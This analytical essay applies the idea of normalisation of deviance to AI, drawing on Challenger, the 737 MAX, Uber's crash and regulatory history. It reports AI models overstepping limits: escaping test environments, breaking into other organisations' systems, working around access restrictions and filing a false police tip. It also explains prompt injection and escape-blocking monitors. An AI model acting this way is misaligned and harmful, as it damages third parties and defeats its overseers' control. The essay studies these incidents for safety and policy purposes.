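Production pressure is one factor. A slipping launch schedule at NASA reversed the burden of proof, so engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe before they could stop it. AI companies compete for customers, and governments treat AI development as a contest between the United States and China, so a researcher who wants to delay a release has to justify it.

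When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, the company gains false assurance that both the model and the tests are sound. It is then less cautious with the next model, even though that model can do more.

Structural secrecy keeps safety researchers' findings from the people who decide on a release. Barkett and colleagues base this claim largely on accounts from researchers who have left the companies, several of whom describe standards eroding with each release that went well. Outside oversight, the last of the four, is weak because the companies write, run and enforce most of the tests meant to restrain them. The expertise needed to check their work also builds up inside the companies.

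Barkett and colleagues think AI is in a worse position than earlier technologies. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had decades of experience with the 737, but none of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old. All four mechanisms also operate in these companies at once.

They acknowledge that this evidence proves little. Resignations and revised safety policies could be signs of normalisation, but they could also come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure how far a rubber seal has eroded, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did. One can add that former employees are a biased sample, because researchers who think standards have improved have little reason to resign and testify.

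### What the Boeing 737 MAX adds

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design, which was quicker and cheaper than developing a new aircraft and spared airlines the cost of simulator training. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in the rare cases when the plane flew at a steep angle. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the plane and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

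The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees acting as its representatives. When FAA engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where developers certify themselves.

The Boeing case is good evidence about weak oversight, but it fits the rest of the theory less well. According to Vaughan, NASA's managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe, while Barkett and colleagues themselves write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode them. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The plane had been in service for only 17 months before the first crash, so Boeing had few safe flights that could have made it overconfident. This looks more like trading safety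 for profit, which a heavy fine might deter.

### Trusting a model because it worked last time

Simon Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) quotes an essay of the same name, published that December, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow instructions consistently, and that an attacker can manipulate them by hiding commands in a web page or email that the model reads, a trick called prompt injection. Companies nevertheless let models take important actions based on such text. Most of the time this goes well, and people gradually stop checking because "it worked last time."

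That experience misleads because rare failures are easy to miss. If an AI agent does something harmful once in every 1,000 tasks, and failures are independent, a team that watches it perform 200 tasks has about an 82% chance of seeing no harm.

Chance of seeing no harm: 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

If the team then stops watching and runs 10,000 tasks a day, it should expect about ten harmful actions daily. Past success is an even worse guide when there are attackers, because they may ignore a system until it controls something worth stealing.

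Rehberger's argument fits Vaughan's concept better than most uses of it outside engineering, because security specialists have long had a rule against acting on untrusted input, and companies are breaking it. It would take research inside the companies to establish whether they no longer notice they are breaking the rule or have decided the convenience justifies it.

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018 is one of the few AI failures that independent investigators have examined in detail. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reports that Uber's cars had driven the same test circuit about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, the company cut the human operators in each car from two to one. It had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to reduce false alarms. Operators could not halt testing if they saw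 a danger. The investigation does not show that the uneventful laps led Uber to cut the second operator, but they would have given the company no reason to think the cut was reckless.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic found three in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems.

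That review missed some runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, and in August the company found a fourth incident dating from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, someone had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. The mistake does not fully excuse the model, because Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model still attacked when researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real.

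On 9 October Anthropic described milder behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitted forms it should have left alone. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the effects minimal.

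One of the forms was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted it on 18 July while inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They criticised the company for the delay, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia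 police* (2026) reports.

Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training to discourage what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. After the more serious incidents, it had already built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

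### Learning or normalisation?

This record is evidence against the simplest version of the thesis. A company that saw such behaviour as normal would have had little reason to search 481 million records, notify the affected organisations or give up live internet access. The January incident is also poor evidence of acceptance, because Anthropic did not know about it for seven months.

But NASA also documented its problems and kept flying. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) similarly reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed or paused some work but "neither is stopping." Disclosures also cover only the companies that choose to make them. And if the reports become frequent, readers may come to see them as routine, as system administrators see Patch Tuesday. OpenAI published six in September, and Anthropic says it wants to publish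 more often.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave them internet access during security tests as standard practice. This looks more like normalisation than anything Anthropic reported about itself. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since changed the practice. It would be useful to know whether a long series of uneventful tests had made the practice seem safe.

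Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could tell the two explanations apart over time. Companies that are learning should tighten their safety policies when new information about danger arrives, while companies that are normalising should loosen them when a competitor gets ahead. The changes of summer and autumn 2026 followed incidents, which favours learning. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was postponing training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This also favours learning, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may have given up little, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A better test will come when a rival releases a stronger model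 and Anthropic has to decide whether to restore its tests' internet access before the monitoring is ready.

### Who decides what counts as a failure rate too high?

Normalisation of deviance requires a standard to deviate from, and AI has few such standards. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that no major regulatory framework for AI, including the European Union's AI Act, puts a number on acceptable risk. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year should therefore average no more than one such failure every 20 years, and a regulator can notice if there are three.

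Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that developers have filled this gap by setting their own thresholds. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people but thought a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. Their main concern is military AI, where they think talk of an arms race has been used to justify lower standards. The argument applies more widely, because a company that sets its own limit can also change it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has drifted.

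A number would not be enough by itself, because software can reliably carry out a wrong specification. Levy and Perl note that nobody has attributed an airliner crash to a failure of software certified under aviation's main standard. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this, because the MCAS software did what its faulty specification required.

### Is the public getting used to AI?

Several organisations have repeatedly surveyed Americans about AI. The Pew Research Center asks whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup, in surveys with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University asks the same about people's own day-to-day lives. Gallup also tracks AI use at work. Stanford University's AI Index reports how many new cases a public database of AI incidents records each year.

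| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023 | 31% in 2025 |
| AI will do more harm than good in own daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 45% in the third quarter of 2025 | 53% in the third quarter of 2026 |
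| Incidents recorded in the year (AI Index) | 149 in 2023 | 362 in 2025 |

AI use and reported AI incidents have both risen, but concern has not moved consistently in either direction. Gallup's figures look like risk normalisation, Quinnipiac's look like the opposite, and Pew's have barely changed since 2023. Differences in the questions may explain part of the disagreement. The most recent of these surveys on concern also predates the incidents of summer 2026. The incident database depends heavily on news coverage, so its count grows when more people use AI or more journalists write about it, even if the systems fail no more often.

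Continued concern doesn't refute risk normalisation, because people may yet relax once AI stops spreading, as Lima and colleagues' results would predict.

Demand for rules has held up as well. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In both of Quinnipiac's surveys, roughly seven in ten thought the government should do more to regulate AI. These answers don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue. Still, a lack of public support cannot explain why Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

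### A resignation and three bills

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Public attention to the risks of AI then rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. This focusing event was a warning from an industry insider, whereas most involve a visible harm. It came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' break-ins, which may have made people more willing to believe it.

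*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft and with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm other people.

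None of these bills is law yet, so it is too early to say whether the resignation or the incidents changed policy. Congress would have to pass them, and it did not pass the rail safety bill that followed the East Palestine derailment.

### Do small errors prepare people for large ones?

Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a fact may learn to check its answers. Quinnipiac's results fit this hopeful view. Between its two surveys, the share of Americans who had never used an AI tool fell from 33 to 27 per cent while pessimism rose, so wider experience did not make the public as a whole more relaxed. But *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who get used to familiar warnings can also pay less attention to ones they haven't seen before. A reader who has heard many stories about silly chatbot mistakes could dismiss a report of a model breaking into a server as another of them.

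A model invents a court case because it produces plausible text without checking it, whereas the break-ins happened because models pursued a task past the limits of what they should do. Being used to the first kind of error teaches people almost nothing about the second. The persistence that Anthropic described in October prepares people better for serious failures, because the same tendency could do serious damage in a model with access to a bank or a power grid.

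In medicine, a smaller disaster did prepare a country for a larger one. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that requirement to hold back thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay from May 2026, describes how Kelsey kept asking for more data while the manufacturer pressed for approval. The drug caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children in countries that had approved it. Few Americans in 1960 were probably thinking about the 1937 deaths, but they were safer because the law passed after those deaths let an official block the drug.

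### Boilers, red flags and car safety

Writers on AI law often draw on this kind of history. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* uses thalidomide and Nader's campaign to argue that industries respond to regulation in the same sequence: they deny the harm, call for more research, say the market will deal with it, and finally accept the rules and find compliance cheaper than they had predicted. The pattern holds in the cases the essay chooses, but the essay leaves out rules that drivers themselves rejected, such as the ignition interlock. As a result, it takes AI companies' objections less seriously than some of them may deserve.

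*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, published in the Washington University Law Review in 2026, describes a failure of the opposite kind. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, and it acted after fatal accidents and lobbying by carriage operators and railway companies, who wanted limits on a competitor. By the 1890s the same rules applied to cars weighing about a ton.

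The article compares these laws with California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As computing got cheaper, increasingly powerful models would have fallen below the cost limit. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 3 per cent of the computing threshold and still outperformed leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

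The article concludes from the steamboat laws that AI regulation needs specific rules, a central agency and control over both how companies build a technology and how people use it. These lessons are in tension. The 1852 Act could safely set a maximum boiler pressure because steel and steam behave the same way every year, while a specific number for AI was out of date within months. The article also criticises the California bill for leaving details to an agency, though the 1871 steamboat law it praises gave an agency broad authority to write safety rules. The steamboat history is better evidence for expert inspectors with real powers than for detailed statutes. Explosions had also fallen sharply after 1852, well before a central agency existed.

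### When the first disaster may come too late

All these analogies come from disasters that left people able to investigate them and time to change the law. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too obscure for anyone to work out what went wrong. In either case, people could not learn from it as they did from the Challenger disaster.

Regulators can learn from a failure too slowly to prevent the next one, even when the cause is reasonably clear. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came 132 days after the first. Copies of an AI model can act in thousands of places at once, so a regulator might have much less time to prevent further failures.

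One objection to acting first is that rules written before anyone has seen the harm tend to target the wrong thing, as the laws requiring flag-bearers did. Society could also recover from most serious AI accidents. If a faulty model shut down a city's hospitals for a day, the result would be terrible, but investigators could find the cause and legislators could respond. The argument for acting first is strong only for harms that would be irreversible or spread too fast for anyone to react, and people disagree about how likely those are.

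Regulators can learn about such harms only from near misses, so it is important that companies report them and that someone outside the company can act on them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act on Three Mile Island because it already had power over reactors, but no American agency yet has comparable power over AI models.
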